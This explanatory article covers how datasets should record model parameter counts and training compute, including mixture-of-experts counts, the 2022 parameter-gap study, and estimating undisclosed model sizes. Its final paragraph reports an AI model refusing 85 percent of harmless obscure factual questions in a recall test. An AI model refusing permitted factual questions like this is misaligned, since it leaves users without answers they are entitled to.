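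Unlike the 2017 Transformer, DeepSeek-V3 has separate input and output vocabulary matrices, with 0.93 billion parameters each. Counting them as shared would lower its total by only 0.1 percent, whereas counting the older model's shared matrices as separate raises its total by 36 percent. Vocabulary matters much less to the total size of a very large model, but it still affects the active count. DeepSeek-V3's dimensions give 37.6 billion active parameters with both matrices and 36.6 billion with only the output matrix. DeepSeek gives 36.7 billion in its notes on the weight files and says this includes both. That is much closer to the lower calculated figure, so DeepSeek may have left one matrix out.

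### The extra module in the download

DeepSeek's download page lists the total size of the model files as 685 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in the paper. The other 14 billion belong to a module that helps to predict more than one token ahead. DeepSeek trained the module with the rest of the model to improve the model's performance. The main model works normally without it, but users can keep it to generate text faster.

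The larger number, 685 billion parameters, became public first. Willison (2024) recorded it on 25 December 2024, before DeepSeek had posted an announcement or description of the model. A compiler who created a row that day and never updated it would have a size about 2 percent higher than the paper's. The difference is too small to matter on most charts, but it could lead someone merging two datasets to treat one model as two.

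A third defensible total is about 682.5 billion, which counts every distinct parameter once. According to DeepSeek's notes on the weight files, the module has 11.5 billion parameters of its own and shares the main model's two vocabulary matrices. The figure of 685 billion evidently includes the shared matrices twice, the same error as counting three vocabulary matrices in the 2017 Transformer.

For most purposes, 671 billion is the best entry because it is the size of the model people need to generate text and matches the developer's headline figure. The module belongs in a note, and the download size in a separate field.

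### Training compute from the wrong count

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens before the later, much smaller stages of training. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives very different results for the two counts:

Active: 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Total: 6 × 671 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The active count is the right one for estimating training compute, because idle experts perform no operations for a given token. Using the total count would put DeepSeek-V3 above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The correct estimate is a third of that level.

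Someone compiling a dataset can catch this mistake by checking the operation count against the hardware. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage of training, on NVIDIA's H800 chips. Performing 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations in that time would require each chip to average about 6,200 trillion per second, roughly three times its peak speed even in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for most of the work. The active parameter count implies about 340 trillion per second, which is plausible.

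The removable module is not part of the 37 billion, but it ran during training, so its operations count toward training compute. By DeepSeek's figures, it uses 2.4 billion parameters per token, including 0.9 billion for looking up the token, which needs no multiplication. The other 1.5 billion raise the compute estimate by about 4 percent, to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The later stages took another 124,000 chip-hours, a little under 5 percent of the time spent on the main stage. Both corrections are much smaller than the factor of 18 between the active and total parameter counts.

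### DeepSeek's models of 2026

The ratio of total to active parameters is higher in some newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, or about 33 to 1. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion total and 13 billion active, or about 22 to 1. Calculating compute from the total would therefore cause a larger error for V4-Pro than for DeepSeek-V3.

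DeepSeek lists both of V4-Pro's parameter counts under the heading "Total model size" on its information sheet for these models. A person can easily tell them apart, but a program written to extract one number could record either.

Even the total has more than one published value. NVIDIA (2026), which released a compressed copy of an August version of V4-Pro, gives 1.65 trillion. The difference of 50 billion parameters may come from rounding, a change between versions or another extra module. It is only 3 percent of the total but as large as the whole active count.

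A model may also have more than one active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists "8B/16B" active parameters for one model. A numerical field can hold only one of these values, and the choice could change a compute estimate by up to a factor of two. A compiler should record both and find out when each applies before doing any calculations.

### Embeddings and "effective" sizes

Developers do not all define active parameters the same way. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives active counts of 5.13 billion and 3.61 billion for two open-weight mixture-of-experts models. These counts include the output vocabulary matrix but not the input embedding table, which has 0.58 billion parameters in each model. Adding the table would raise the counts by 11 and 16 percent. Leaving it out suits compute estimates, because looking up a token takes no multiplication, but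 the counts are then not strictly comparable with those that include it.

Google uses another measure, "effective" parameters, for Gemma 3n, a family of small models for phones and laptops. The E in the names of its two main sizes, E2B and E4B, stands for "effective". Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* says that E2B normally loads more than 5 billion parameters but can run with 1.91 billion in memory. Software can skip the parameters that process images and sound when they aren't needed, and keep some embedding parameters in fast storage outside the model's working memory.

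An effective count therefore indicates how much memory a model needs under favourable conditions, whereas an active count is the number of parameters it uses for each token. The two differ because a model still uses the embeddings that software has moved out of memory. Recording E2B with 2 billion total parameters would understate its size by more than half.

Google's pages also differ on the full size. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n*, a guide for developers, gives 5 billion parameters for E2B and 8 billion for E4B. The text of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n model card* on Hugging Face gives 6 billion for E2B, while the site's automatic counter on the same page shows 5 billion. Someone compiling a dataset could find a source for listing E2B at 1.91, 2, 5 or 6 billion.

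E4B also contains the parameters of E2B, so anyone adding up the parameters that Google released in this family would count some of them twice. Developers can extract models of intermediate sizes from E4B, so a rule that every size gets its own row would set no natural limit on the number of rows.

### Compressed files and rounded names

When a paper gives no size, the dataset's compiler can work it out from the model's files, but only if they know how the files store the parameters. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which makes the parameters less precise but does not reduce their number.

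DeepSeek-V3 takes up 687.9 gigabytes, according to Willison, or about one byte for each of its 685 billion stored parameters. Many other models use two bytes per parameter, so someone who assumed that format would infer only about 344 billion parameters. The error is larger for gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI stores most of its parameters at 4.25 bits each. Its file is 60.8 gibibytes, or about 65 billion bytes, so the same assumption would give 33 billion parameters instead of the actual 117 billion.

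Software that counts the numbers in a file can make a similar mistake. A reply in *Parameter Count & Shape Discrepancies in 4-bit vs. Higher bit LLM models*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, explains that computers usually handle whole bytes, so a program may pack two 4-bit parameters into one byte. Other formats pack eight parameters into one 32-bit number. In *Confusion about size on disk*, the Hugging Face user laiviet describes loading a compressed copy of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and counting 1.13 billion numbers. A matrix that should have had 4,096 × 4,096 entries had only 4,096 × 512. The total is about a sixth of the real size, rather than an eighth, because the file leaves some parameters uncompressed.

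These errors can affect the model sizes that Hugging Face displays. In *Wrong automatic detection of nb of parameters & precision (dataset card bug)*, another user, Jeronymous, complained that the site showed the wrong size for a model with 6.7 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. Pruna AI, which had published the compressed version, replied that the file's description of its number format might be the cause. For a compressed copy, it is safer to use the original model's parameter count than the one Hugging Face displays.

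Parameter counts in model names can be imprecise. OpenAI says that it uses "120b" and "20b" for simplicity, and that the models have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters. The download page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, shows 120 billion, which may also be rounded but could be a miscount. In the compressed format, each group of 32 parameters shares an extra number that sets its scale. Counting these numbers as parameters would add about 3.6 billion, for a total of 120.4 billion.

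Readers can also miscalculate a model's size from its name. Mixtral 8x22B is a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts in each layer, and multiplying 8 by 22 billion gives 176 billion parameters. Its actual total is about 140 billion, as Epoch AI notes in an article on the cost of running such models. The experts share the attention sublayers and some other parts, so the multiplication counts those parts eight times.

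### Fields for an unambiguous record

A few extra fields would remove most of these ambiguities. For DeepSeek-V3, a compiler could fill them in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Mixture-of-experts |
| Total parameters | 671 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion |
| Vocabulary matrices | Separate, 0.93 billion each; DeepSeek states that the active count includes both |
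| Parts left out of the total | Prediction module, 11.5 billion of its own |
| Parameters in the download | 685 billion |
| Storage format | Mostly 8 bits per parameter |
| Basis | Reported in the technical report |

The most important step is to record total and active parameters separately. DeepSeek's own comparison of models has separate rows for architecture, active parameters and total parameters. For a dense model, the compiler should enter the same number in both fields. Leaving the active field blank would make a dense model indistinguishable from a mixture-of-experts model whose active count nobody has found.

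The active parameter count suits estimates of training compute and the total count suits estimates of storage, but the cost of running a model depends on both. A model can process many tokens of a long prompt at once, so arithmetic is usually the main limit and the active count is the better guide. When the model has to produce a reply quickly, the chips handle fewer tokens at a time and spend more time reading parameters from memory. The total count then matters more, because different tokens use different experts.

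Epoch AI estimates that, for fast replies to short prompts, a model that uses an eighth of its parameters costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size. By a similar calculation, Mixtral 8x22B, which has 140 billion parameters in total, is comparable to a dense model with about 90 billion. These are rough rules based on assumptions about chips and model design, but they show why neither the total parameter count nor the number used is enough to predict speed or cost.

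The choice between total and active parameters can reverse a comparison in a chart of model size. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many in total but uses only about one-eleventh as many for each token. The choice also changes the apparent rate of growth. From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, total parameters rose by a factor of 2.4, while active parameters rose by a factor of 1.3. A chart that mixes the two counts could show a jump or a fall even if model sizes had not changed.

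## The missing mid-sized models of 2022: which variant goes into the record

When a paper describes several models, whoever compiles the dataset has to decide which ones to include. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues found that their dataset of 238 notable models had many recent language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and a cluster with more than 70 billion, but none in between. They called this the parameter gap. Their dataset included only the largest model from each paper, so it left out some mid-sized models.

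### How unusual the gap was

Derek Jones, another researcher, had noticed the gap first. To test whether it could be due to chance, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that model size grows exponentially with some random variation:

log(size) = β × year + ε

Here β is the growth rate and ε is a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. They fitted both to the 238 models, then generated 238 random sizes for the same dates and measured the widest empty size range with at least ten models on each side. They repeated this 10,000 times. The real gap spans 0.54 orders of magnitude, and they estimated the chance of a gap that wide at about 1 in 100,000.

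The researchers already knew where the real gap was, so it was sensible to search the simulations for the widest gap at any size. But the probability of 1 in 100,000 is less reliable than it looks. It must involve some extrapolation, because the smallest share above zero that 10,000 simulations can produce is 1 in 10,000. The simulation also assumes one steady growth rate since the 1950s, although the same study found that growth sped up sharply in 2018. And it treats each model's size as independent, although developers watch one another. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and two later projects, OPT-175B and a BigScience model, chose almost exactly the same size.

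Only language models and a mixed "other" group, which includes speech and drawing systems, had grown large enough to pass the gap. When the two groups were tested separately, the chance of such a gap was 0.02 for language models and 0.23 for the other group. The language result is more relevant, but its 1 in 50 chance is much weaker evidence than 1 in 100,000. Only 12 of the 71 language models were above the gap, two more than the test's minimum.

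### The models that were left out

Villalobos and colleagues knew of four models inside the gap that were not in their data. Three were smaller versions of models they had recorded: HyperCLOVA with 39 billion parameters, PaLM with 62 billion and FLAN with 68 billion. The fourth, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, met none of their criteria for notability.

They replied that the recording rule explains why the smaller versions are missing, but not why no paper's largest model fell in the range. At least one paper besides Anthropic's did have its largest model in that range. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described five sizes of a model that writes computer programs, the largest with 41.1 billion parameters. It appeared in March 2022, four months before the gap study. AlphaCode probably met the notability test, since it solved 34.2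 percent of the competition problems held back for testing, while earlier systems had solved about 1 to 5 percent on existing datasets. Programming models were also in scope, since the study's list of language models includes OpenAI's Codex.

The table shows how much the widest empty range between 20 and 70 billion parameters shrinks when the missing models are added:

| Models added | Widest empty range | Orders of magnitude |
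|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 70 billion | 0.54 |
| Anthropic's model | 20 to 52 billion | 0.41 |
| AlphaCode | 20 to 41 billion | 0.31 |
| The three smaller versions | 20 to 39 billion | 0.29 |
| All five | 20 to 39 billion | 0.29 |

Adding AlphaCode alone shrinks the gap by more than 40 percent, because the test measures the width of an empty range and one model near the middle splits it. Adding the three smaller versions shrinks it by almost half. Testing whether a gap of 0.3 orders of magnitude is unusual would require rerunning the simulation with the smaller versions from every paper, not just these three.

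The reply is therefore partly right. Papers whose largest model fell in the range were rare, with two known examples compared with 27 models above the gap. But the very low probability depends on the range being completely empty, and those two models were in it.

The recording rule also affected how the gap appeared to change over time. The gap was a full order of magnitude wide when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues report that FLAN narrowed it to 0.91 orders of magnitude in 2021, which fits a recorded size of about 137 billion parameters. If they had also recorded FLAN's 68-billion-parameter version, the gap would have narrowed to about 0.60 that year.

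### Why developers might have avoided these sizes

Villalobos and colleagues thought competition with GPT-3 was the best-supported explanation. GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier language model, so beating it at generating text usually required a very large model too. Other developers could work on other problems with cheaper models. Most models above the gap were indeed notable for setting records in generating English or Chinese text, while those below it included models for Arabic, Japanese and language understanding. But if this explanation is right, other sudden jumps in size should also have left gaps, and none followed Word2Vec, a 2013 system for representing words that was also about ten times as large as its predecessors.

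The researchers' other main explanation is hardware. Training takes much more memory than storing the parameters, so one chip could train a model of only 1 or 2 billion parameters, and a server with 8 or 16 chips could train one of about 20 billion. Beyond that, developers had to split the model across servers connected by a slower network, which took a lot of engineering work. Once they had done that work, a much larger model was better value than one just over the limit. The threshold is well documented, but developers who corresponded with the researchers did not describe it as a major factor in their decisions.

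A similar limit applies to running a model, because a single chip could hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. But Meta released OPT-175B to widen access to large models, even though running it took 16 chips.

AlphaCode fits the first explanation fairly well, since it was built to solve programming problems and did not compete with GPT-3 on general text. It is weaker evidence against the hardware explanation, because Li and colleagues split their two largest models across Google's TPU chips, while the 20-billion limit was worked out for servers with ordinary graphics chips.

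### One fast trend or a slower one with a cluster above it

The gap also affects how fast models seem to have grown. Villalobos and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of size, first for all the models after 2018 together and then for those above and below the gap separately:

| Models | Number | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
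| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below the gap | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above the gap | 27 | About 0 | Not meaningful | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of size that the line accounts for. All three values after 2018 are low, so models released at the same time varied widely in size.

Splitting the data turns one fast trend into a slower trend and a flat cluster of very large models. The difference matters for forecasts because growth of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year multiplies size by 63 over two years, while growth of 0.5 multiplies it by 10.

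But the split itself lowers the growth rate. Models above 70 billion parameters appeared only from 2020, so removing them takes the largest models out of the later years and flattens the line through the rest. This would happen even if a single trend had produced all the data. The slower rate therefore fairly describes the models below the gap, but it is not evidence of two separate trends. Villalobos and colleagues warned that dividing so few models into groups could lead to overfitting, or mistaking noise for a pattern.

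A doubling time is of little use for the models above the gap. The paper gives 209 months, while Villalobos and colleagues' online summary gives minus 14.2 months for the same 27 models. The formula divides by the slope, so when the slope is close to zero, a tiny change in it can make the doubling time enormous or negative.

Two early mixture-of-experts models, GShard and Switch, also distort the size trend among language models above the gap. Their total parameter counts were very high for their time, so the models in this group seem to shrink over the following years. Without these two models, the trend is flat. Recording their active parameters instead of total parameters would also have moved them down the chart.

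### The gap has since filled

Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, and it did. Meta released its first LLaMA models, with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). That was seven months after the gap study, and the 65-billion-parameter model would have counted under the study's rule because it was the largest in its family. By July, MPT-30B and Falcon-40B were also available for Touvron and colleagues to compare with Llama 2.

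Models of this size are now common. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has 27 billion parameters, and *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested dense 27-billion-parameter models from three successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen series. Only a count from a full dataset could show whether there are still fewer models in this size range than in the ranges on either side.

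Whether a mixture-of-experts model falls in the 2022 gap depends on which parameters are counted. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) includes a model whose 57 billion total parameters put it inside the gap, but only 14 billion of them are active, which would put it below. DeepSeek-V3 is far above the gap with 671 billion total parameters, but its 37 billion active parameters would put it inside.

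### Five rules applied to one family

Alibaba's Qwen3 family shows how much the choice of variant matters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six dense models and two mixture-of-experts models, all trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The names of the last two give their total and active parameters. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives more exact figures for the smaller one, 30.5 billion and 3.3 billion. The compute values below come from the rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

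| Variant | Total parameters, billions | Active parameters, billions | Initial training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 4 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 8 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 14 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 | 3.3 | 7.1 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 32 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

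The smallest model has the same size and number of training tokens as one of the European Commission's unnamed examples, so it is probably the model the Commission used.

The model with the most parameters is not the one that took the most compute. Qwen3-32B took about 45 percent more than Qwen3-235B-A22B, because it uses all its parameters for every token. Five common ways of recording a family give these results:

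| Rule | Rows | Models recorded | Median total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 1 | 235B-A22B | 235 billion |
| Most training compute | 1 | 32B | 32 billion |
| Up to three best models | 3 | 235B-A22B, 32B, 30B-A3B | 32 billion |
| Every size | 8 | All eight | 11 billion |
| One family record | 1 | All eight, nested inside | Depends on the analyst's choice |

Qwen3-30B-A3B is only narrowly the third of the best models. Before the later stages of training, it beat Qwen3-14B on 10 of the report's 15 benchmarks. Choosing Qwen3-14B instead would not change the median of 32 billion parameters.

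Recording only the largest model suits a study of how large models have become, but it is a poor choice for studying which sizes developers avoid, because it leaves out most of the models they trained. Under this rule, Qwen3 would add nothing between 20 and 70 billion parameters, although two of its models are in that range. Epoch AI's founders used a looser rule in the 2021 table that preceded the gap study. They recorded either the largest model or the one the paper presented as its main model, and sometimes several.

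Epoch AI now prefers the version that used the most compute and adds others if they are notable in their own right. This suits studies of how fast the largest training runs are growing. The method takes more work, since the person compiling the dataset may have to estimate compute for every variant before choosing one. It also understates the compute a developer used to train a whole family. Initial training for all eight Qwen3 models took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Qwen3-32B accounts for 37 percent of that.

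In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how much of the improvement in image recognition came from better methods and how much from more compute and data. They took at most three of the top models from each paper. Models from one paper share a date and often a method but can differ in compute, which helps separate the effect of compute from that of time. This is harder with a dataset of only the largest models, because compute tends to rise with release date. Erdil and Besiroglu also left out other researchers' later rebuilds of older models, since these might have benefited from newer software. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

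Recording every size is best for studying gaps, or for finding out which models people can run on a particular computer, but it gives more weight to developers who release many sizes. In a simple average, Qwen3 would count eight times and DeepSeek-V3 once. An analyst can correct this by giving each Qwen3 row a weight of one-eighth. Epoch AI's 2024 manual described another solution, a field that marked smaller members of a family for exclusion from statistical analysis. Those models stayed in the database for researchers who needed them.

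A rule to record "every size" must also define whether unreleased sizes count. Touvron and colleagues did not release the 34-billion version of Llama 2 because they had not had time to test its safety thoroughly. The median is 23.5 billion parameters for the four trained sizes and 13 billion for the three released ones. The rule must also cover copies of a model in different number formats. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* treats two formats of the same Qwen 3.8 model as separate configurations. This is useful for comparing their performance, but in a dataset of models it would count one trained model twice.

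A single record for each model family suits a study of how often developers release new models. Some schemas allow that record to include a nested list of variants. This is the most flexible choice because an analyst can later apply any of the other rules, provided that the compiler enters the size and training details of every variant.

### Fine-tuned versions and double counting

Fine-tuning can turn one model into many. *Large Language Models* describes Alpaca, for example, as a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and Vicuna-13B came from a larger LLaMA model. In Epoch AI's database, 709 of the 3,731 records (19 percent) list a base model that the recorded model was built from. It is reasonable to count these derived models in a study of how many models people released, but not in a study of how many they trained from scratch.

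Adding up training compute causes a more serious error. Epoch AI's figure for a fine-tuned model includes the initial training, so each such record repeats its base model's compute. Llama 2-70B took about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Meta also released a version fine-tuned for conversation. If a dataset listed both models, their total would exceed 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although Meta did the initial training only once.

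Epoch AI's separate field for fine-tuning compute would avoid the problem, but only 260 records have a value in it, at most 37 percent of the models with a named base model. For the others, a researcher can look up the base model and subtract its compute, if that value is available.

Epoch AI leaves the time spent on a previously published base model out of training time, but includes the base model's compute in training compute. Suppose a developer fine-tuned Llama 2-70B for one day on the same number of chips that Meta had used for 72 days, at the same speed. The compute field would cover 73 days of work and the time field only one. Dividing compute by time would make the chips appear to have run 73 times as fast as they did.

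Double counting can even create an apparent parameter gap. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters almost unchanged, so every model fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B adds another point at about 7 billion. With enough of these, a chart would show clusters at the sizes of the most popular base models and fewer points between them, even if developers had trained base models at evenly spaced sizes. To test for a gap in current data, a researcher should include every size that developers trained from scratch and leave out the fine-tuned versions.

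## GPT-4 and its successors: recording models whose size is not published

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 in 2020, but it left the size, hardware and training compute out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Anyone who wants to fill in those fields has to estimate the values. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. It gives this as an example of a speculative estimate, with a 90 percent range that extends by a factor of 31 in each direction, so the top of the range is almost 1,000 times the bottom.

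### From estimates to blanks

*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) describes a timeline of leading models in which none of the training compute figures come from the developers. The figures for earlier models are estimates, and almost every model from the past year lacks even a rough one. About half of the notable models on Our World in Data's chart have no training compute value.

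The share of "reported" values is a poor measure of secrecy on its own, because Our World in Data counts even careful calculations from published details, such as the one for Llama 2-70B, as estimates. Blank entries are better evidence that disclosure has declined, because they usually mean that developers published too little for even a crude calculation. Thompson (2026), who keeps a table of more than 800 language models at LifeArchitect.ai, dates the decline to about 2023, when DeepMind stopped publishing detailed training papers.

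### Press reports and leaks

In an article on the cost of running models, Epoch AI takes GPT-4 to be a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion total parameters and 16 experts, two of which process each token. It puts the attention sublayers, which every token uses, at 55 billion parameters. None of these numbers comes from OpenAI, but they can be checked against one another:

active parameters ≈ 55 billion + (1,800 − 55) billion × 2/16 ≈ 273 billion

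Epoch AI uses 275 billion. The numbers are consistent, but they could all come from one mistaken leak. Ten articles that repeat a single leak are likewise only one piece of evidence.

A compiler can use leaked figures in the usual hardware calculation of training compute, but the uncertainties multiply. If a news story says a training run used 10,000 to 20,000 chips for two to four months, and utilisation was between 30 and 50 percent, the highest estimate is 6.7 times the lowest, even if the story is true. Epoch AI's "Likely" label can apply to an estimate based on a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast or the size of a data centre.

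Executives sometimes disclose partial information about a model's size. In November 2025 the head of xAI said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 has 6 trillion. These values are developer-reported, but they come without documentation or a count of active parameters. Reports in 2026 of models with 10 trillion parameters or more are still unconfirmed, so they belong in a record's notes, not its parameter field.

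A remark can also be informative but too general to enter in a dataset. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He did not say which models these were, so a compiler cannot fill in any row from his remark.

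### Price and speed of service

Companies that sell access to a model publish a price per token, and anyone can measure how fast the model replies. Price and speed both depend on size, because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory as they generate text. To estimate the size, an analyst assumes a type of chip, a number format, a number of requests handled together and a profit margin, then looks for the size that would produce the observed price and speed.

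In 2024 Epoch AI concluded from this reasoning that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had significantly fewer parameters than GPT-4. Thompson lists GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters, a ninth of GPT-4's rumoured size, but also quotes a warning from Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, that an estimate of about 200 billion for an OpenAI model "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

Mixture-of-experts models make the method less certain. By Epoch AI's calculation, GPT-4 costs about as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters when it processes a long prompt. For fast replies to short prompts, Epoch AI combines three costs. Reading memory is like that of a dense model with 1,800 billion parameters and gets half the weight. The number of layers to work through is like that of a 400-billion model, and communication between chips is like that of a 635-billion model. These get a quarter each:

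1,800^0.5 × 400^0.25 × 635^0.25 ≈ 950 billion

An analyst who assumed GPT-4 was dense could therefore estimate its size at 275 billion or 950 billion parameters, depending on which service they looked at, and both figures are well below 1.8 trillion.

McCandlish's remark led one outside estimator to rework a guess of this kind. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov explained an earlier estimate that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That assumed 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. To fit a total below 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov halved the ratio of tokens to parameters, lowered the assumed chip utilisation and changed the number format. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters, which at 60 tokens each gives:

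6 × 450 × 10⁹ × 27 × 10¹² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Different assumptions about the same prices reduced the estimated size by about 30 percent and the estimated compute by a factor of four.

### Benchmark scores

If a developer publishes little except benchmark scores, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from those. It collects scores for models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the score of the developer's model. To check the method, it holds back some of the scores and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable. It also considers anything known about the developer's computing resources.

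An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top, so small differences between high scores turn into large differences in compute. Take an imaginary benchmark with this curve, where *x* is the logarithm of training compute to base ten:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*x* − 24)))

On this test, moving from 50 to 60 percent corresponds to 1.6 times as much compute, and moving from 95 to 97 percent corresponds to 1.8 times as much. But a different prompt could easily change a score by two percentage points.

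Better training methods cause a more systematic error. A newer model can reach the same score as an older one with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the newer model's compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. To estimate compute for the leading language models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient.

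The error in a size estimate can be large if the reference models are out of date. According to one published estimate, the Densing Law, the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. At that rate, an estimate based on year-old models would be about 11 times too high.

### Factual recall

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looks for a clue to a model's size that does not shift with better training methods. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to have stored the year a small museum opened. Earlier experiments suggest that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter. Picking one year out of about 500 takes 9 bits, so each such date needs between two and five parameters.

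This limit alone is almost no help in estimating a large model's size. Li's test has 1,400 questions, and at 9 bits each, fewer than 7,000 parameters could in principle hold all the answers. The estimates also depend on a comparison with models of known size and on the assumption that models learn common facts first and only larger models have room for rare ones.

A language model wrote 401 of Li's questions, mostly easy ones, because it cannot write questions about facts it has not learned. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six models, ordered from one with 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unpublished. A question belongs to the lowest tier whose model answers it correctly, and the seventh tier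 is for questions that none of the six answers correctly. A later check removed 89 questions, mostly because several people or places shared a name.

A separate language model grades the answers, and a model's accuracy is the average of its scores on the seven tiers. Li fitted a line to the results of 93 open-weight models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + constant

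The line has an R² of 0.91. A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher, so one extra point implies a model 16 percent larger, and five extra points imply one about twice as large.

To test the method, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and used it to predict the omitted model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent of the predictions were within a factor of three. Some were far off, such as about 490 billion parameters for an NVIDIA model that has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

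Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts. A recall test therefore cannot supply the active parameter count needed to calculate training compute. The fit for these models is looser than the overall R² of 0.91, partly because their sizes span a narrower range. Many leading closed models probably have this design, so the overall figure may overstate the reliability of their size estimates.

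Li first released the paper in April 2026 and later changed the scoring. The original version subtracted marks for wrong answers. Two outside readers pointed out that the estimates for leading models depended heavily on the size of this penalty, and that the code did not score the tiers as the paper described. The revised version has no penalty. The table compares the two sets of estimates, in trillions of parameters, using the original figures that Thompson reprints:

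| Model | First version | Revised version | Revised 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| Grok-4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 to 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 to 9.6 |

The revised estimates put Claude Opus 4.6 at about half the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro, down from more than four times its size. For both Claude models, the first estimate lies outside the revised range, so the ranges leave out the uncertainty from the choice of scoring rule. The fit to the open-weight models barely changed, however. Li found that different penalties changed R² by at most 0.03 but changed the estimates for closed models by a factor of two or three. A good fit to models of known size is therefore weak evidence that the estimates for closed models are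 right.

Later training is the clearest source of bias. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85 percent of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent. The revised scoring counts a refusal the same as not knowing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower overall, which on Li's line corresponds to a model about 22 times smaller. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

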